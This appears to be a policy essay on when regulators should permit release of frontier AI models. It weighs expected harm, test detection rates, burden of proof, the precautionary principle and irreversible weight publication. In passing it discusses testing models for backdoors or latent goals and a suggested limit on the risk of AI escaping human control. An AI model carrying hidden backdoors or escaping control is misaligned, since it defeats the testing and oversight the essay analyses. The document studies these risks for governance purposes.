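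Suppose the benefit is $2 billion, and there is a 5% chance that the model could talk a novice through making a dangerous virus. (All the dollar figures in these examples are invented.) If the harm is $100 billion, the expected harm before testing is $5 billion, so the official should block the model. A clean result from a test with an 80% detection rate lowers the probability to about 1% and the expected harm to about $1 billion, so she should release it. But if the harm is $1 trillion, the expected harm after the same test is still about $10 billion. For release to be justified, the probability would have to fall below 0.2%, which would take a clean result from a test with a detection rate of about 96%.

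Following this rule leads to many mistakes. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 960 pass the test, and 10 of those are dangerous. Releasing all 960 would bring $1.92 trillion in benefits. If each dangerous model does $100 billion of harm, the total is $1 trillion, and the public is better off despite ten wrongful releases. If each does $1 trillion of harm, the official should block all 960, although 950 of those decisions are mistakes.

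The table shows the detection rate a clean test needs before release is worthwhile, again with a benefit of $2 billion.

| Harm if the model has the property | Starting probability 1% | Starting probability 5% | Starting probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | No test needed | No test needed | 75% |
| $100 billion | No test needed | 61% | 98% |
| $1 trillion | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

Two people can therefore accept the rule completely and still disagree about nearly every release, because they put different numbers into it.

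### Who should prove each number

The developer should have to establish the detection rate, since it runs the tests and can measure how often they find planted properties. If it can't show that the rate is high, the regulator should assume it is low.

The starting probability is harder to set, because each side would choose a figure that suits it. A regulator could publish a figure for each class of model, and anyone who wanted a different one would have to justify it. For example, the contractor's deleted training files would justify a higher probability of a backdoor, and careful filtering of the training data would justify a lower probability of hazardous knowledge.

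Neither side has special knowledge of the harm, which depends on hospitals and power grids as much as on the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then comparing the totals with and without AI. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence for a defensible number. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even for a harm that happens every day, the uncertainty is as wide as the gap that reversed the decision in the example. A public body should set the estimate of harm in advance, since it also involves judgments about the value of lives.

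The developer knows the most about its model's benefits, but it has a reason to count benefits that a competitor's model already provides. Those should be left out, and so should harms that a competitor's model already makes possible. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because attackers can already use a rival's. If that's true, most of its customers could probably use the rival's too, so its model would add little benefit as well.

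### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for certainty. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes versions of different strengths. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a weak one, that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest version comes from a European conference on the seas, which declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

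The weak version of the precautionary principle would let a government act on a suspected backdoor before anyone triggers it, but it doesn't settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Wingspread does, by putting the burden of proof on the proponent, but as Sunstein points out, the outcome then depends on what the proponent has to show. The conference's version would ban every frontier model, because some doubt always remains.

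Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle and rejects the strong ones. He argues that regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids regulation. For example, delaying a drug can lead to deaths, and blocking a model that finds flaws in hospital software could leave hospitals open to attack. Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of regulation because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An AI-made virus is easier to picture than an attack on a hospital that a blocked model would have prevented.

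Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle hardly anyone holds. In Sachs's version, the default is to regulate a serious threat, but the proponent can rebut that presumption. Legislators decide how much risk is acceptable, and they could even let the proponent win by showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. For AI, that would be the release rule with the burden on the developer. Until the developer meets that burden, the law could impose something milder than a ban, such as warnings or partial restrictions. Sachs points out that the United States has long required approval for drugs and pesticides and still has a very innovative drug industry.

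This answers the charge of paralysis, because a rule about who loses always gives a result. But legislators still have to choose the acceptable level of risk without help from the principle. When they do, they have to consider the hospitals as well as the virus, as Sunstein wanted.

Sachs also has a good objection to relying on costs and benefits alone. A project can pass a cost-benefit test while imposing billions of dollars of harm on people who gain nothing from it. The release rule has this flaw, since it lets benefits to customers and investors offset risks to everyone else. A legislature could correct for this by counting harm to bystanders double. With harm of $100 billion, the highest acceptable probability would then fall from 2% to 1%, and the model that passed its 80% test would narrowly fail.

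### Releases that nobody can undo

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They compare AI with climate change, on which small island states said in 1991 that they couldn't wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also cite a 2024 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions against marine pollution from greenhouse gases without waiting for scientific certainty. Lawyers disagree about how far the principle extends beyond the environment and health, but the practical argument for precaution is strong when the first clear sign of a property might be a catastrophe.

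The calculation also changes when release is irreversible, because an official who blocks a model can still release it later. Suppose a company wants to publish its model's weights, which would bring $2 billion of benefits evenly over two years and do $100 billion of harm if the model is hazardous. After one clean test, the expected harm is about $1 billion, so publishing immediately is worth about $1 billion on average. A second test, also with an 80% detection rate but with independent blind spots, would take six months and cost the public $500 million in delayed benefits, but it would cut the expected harm to $200 million. Waiting for the second test is therefore worth about $1.3 billion on average, so the official should wait even though the model already passes the release rule.

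Staged release can do better still. The company could offer the model to vetted customers from its own servers during those six months and publish the weights only if the second test is clean. If this limited access brought half the usual benefit at negligible risk, the plan would be worth about $1.5 billion. If the test found something, the company could switch the model off, which would be impossible once thousands of people had copied the weights.

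Waiting may achieve less if attackers have other options. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long different groups would take to get an equivalent of a restricted model, for instance by stealing it or using a foreign one. In his baseline, which he assumes rather than measures, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After a year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having an equivalent and the defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing the weights at the start would therefore help the defenders more than it would help these attackers.

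However, casual attackers may have no alternative to the model, so publication would give them almost its full benefit. Commey also adds a penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them. In his simulations, each of the four policies he compares is best under some assumptions. These policies include keeping the model restricted and publishing it with few safeguards.

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and the head start lasts six months, they have about a 52% chance of finishing in time under Commey's assumptions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which applies game theory to the same problem, also finds that the outcome depends more on the gap between defenders and attackers than on the newest model's capability. These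 arguments suit cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. They are weaker for biological viruses, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch.

### When the possible loss has no limit

If extinction is infinitely bad, as some people believe, the release rule blocks any model with the slightest chance of causing it, whatever the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note the same difficulty in safety engineering, where multiplying a negligible probability by an unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk. But blocking a model might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. Both choices would then carry infinite expected harm, which brings back the paralysis Sunstein described.

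British safety regulation uses a different test, requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For example, it might have to pay $600 million for a safeguard that prevents $500 million of expected harm, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. Developers can show that they meet this test even when nobody can quantify the worst case, but meeting it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low enough for release.

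Sunstein later accepted a limited precautionary principle for catastrophes. According to Sachs, it says governments should reduce catastrophic risks when the cost isn't huge and the money isn't needed for more pressing problems. Sachs complains that this leaves little room for precaution, since reducing such risks is almost always expensive. The principle would probably support the six-month delay in the example, but not an indefinite ban on frontier models.

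### A standard that rises with the stakes

The release rule also implies a standard of proof, since release is worthwhile only if the probability that the model has the harmful property is below B/H, the benefit of release divided by the harm. If the benefit is $2 billion and the property would do $10 billion of harm, a developer should have to show that its model is at least 80% likely to lack the property. The figure rises to 98% for $100 billion of harm and 99.8% for $1 trillion. If the government bears the burden, it should have to show only that the probability that the model has the property is above 20%, 2% or 0.2%, respectively. With the same $2 billion benefit, "more likely than not" would be the right standard only if the harm were $4 billion.

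Courts already adjust the standard of proof to the harm a mistake would do. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies convicting only when guilt is at least 91% likely. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance, before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because the patient has more to lose from a mistake than the state does.

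Almost anyone can describe a trillion-dollar disaster, so if officials could raise the estimate of harm during a case, they could lower their own standard of proof whenever they were losing. A legislature could prevent this by fixing a few levels of harm in advance and assigning a standard of proof to each. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recommend matching the likelihood of a bad outcome to its severity, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than wait for better data.

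The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. A faint suspicion about an AI model could lead to a second test, and a stronger suspicion could lead to a limit on who may use it. This avoids basing every decision on a single threshold, but a government that needs strong evidence before imposing any controls could act too late.

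### Burdens that nobody can meet

The journalist Ronald Bailey compared strong precaution to demanding that a newborn prove it will never become a serial killer. Sachs replies that strong precaution doesn't require proof of zero risk. His reply is convincing for hazardous knowledge but less so for latent goals, where developers can't yet show even that the risk is moderately low.

It would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to do the impossible, but refusing permission to sell is different. If engineers can't yet calculate whether a new kind of bridge will stand, a city doesn't wrong the builder by keeping traffic off it. The government can't prove that a latent goal is present either, so the impossibility of proof doesn't favor either side. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, so the choice should depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

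In *Addington*, the Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for civil commitment, partly because psychiatry might never be able to supply it. A legislature could likewise lower the standard for AI to one that developers can meet. But a hospital can discharge a patient committed by mistake, and lowering the standard is much riskier when nobody can reverse the mistake. The legislature could also change what developers have to prove, for example by asking about safeguards.

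A regulator that keeps a standard no one can meet should say that it is imposing a ban and set a date to review it. The length of the ban may depend on research that nobody has done. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares limits on danger with limits on delay. It discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month. A company at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11%, so the cap is far looser than the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for AI escaping human control.

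Even so, the final model in the paper's calculations is about 57 times too dangerous without protections, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. The delay would be about a year and a half if each halving took three months, or almost six years if each took a year. A deadline would limit the delay, but the risk would depend on how much the researchers had achieved by then.

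### Probabilities without a record

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the probabilities these calculations need. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and nobody has a theory that predicts it as physics predicts asteroid impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

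A forecaster's record doesn't help much with rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who forecasts perfectly except that she never gives a probability below 1%. A common scoring method would need around a hundred million forecasts to detect her mistake. They warn that multiplying such an unreliable number by an enormous harm can justify drastic policies. They would put the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

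The argument is about extinction, and it applies less strongly to whether a particular model can help a novice make a virus, because testers can run trials on that question and improve their estimates. The argument does count against precise estimates of H, which depend on attacks that have never happened.

Still, an official has to decide whether to release a model even if she declines to give a probability. If she releases the model in the $1 trillion example for a benefit of $2 billion, she is acting as if the chance of the property were below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgment with no track record behind it. Their concern for freedom is a good reason to make governments explain restrictions. But a release also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably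 ask for an explanation too.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that single probabilities describe these risks poorly, but he doesn't conclude that governments should hold back. He would separate the evidence for a danger, the evidence against it and what nobody knows. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you have evidence for a star on one side in six, but as many as four sides might have one. A single estimate of one in three hides that range.

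An evaluator checking a model for a backdoor might assign 0% to evidence that one exists, 20% to evidence that none does, and 80% to ignorance. Whichever side had the burden of proof would then lose, because the government couldn't prove there was a backdoor and the developer couldn't rule out one that was still 80% plausible. Lohn thinks that so much ignorance might justify stronger action, but his method doesn't establish which side should lose. He also admits that experts' answers can be combined in several ways, some of which give strange results.

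### Finding the source of a disagreement

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists trade-offs in release decisions among the problems that still need a method. Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence for a danger is and how strong the evidence against it is. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could still see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and differ only about how much evidence there is against one.

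Better data would narrow some of the gaps. Governments could measure how quickly hospitals and electricity companies install protections, and how long attackers take to obtain equivalents of restricted models. Developers could publish forecasts of what staged releases will reveal, such as how often users get past the safeguards, and compare them with what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor object much less to forecasts of events that aren't unique or rare, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Better evidence about how fast safety research reduces risk would show whether a strict standard means a short or long delay.

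Before commissioning better tests, a legislature could ask both sides how likely the property would have to be before they would block the model. If both say 2%, they disagree about the evidence, and better tests might settle it. If one says 0.01% and the other says 50%, they disagree about how bad it is to allow a model that has the property compared with blocking one that lacks it, and better tests probably won't resolve that.
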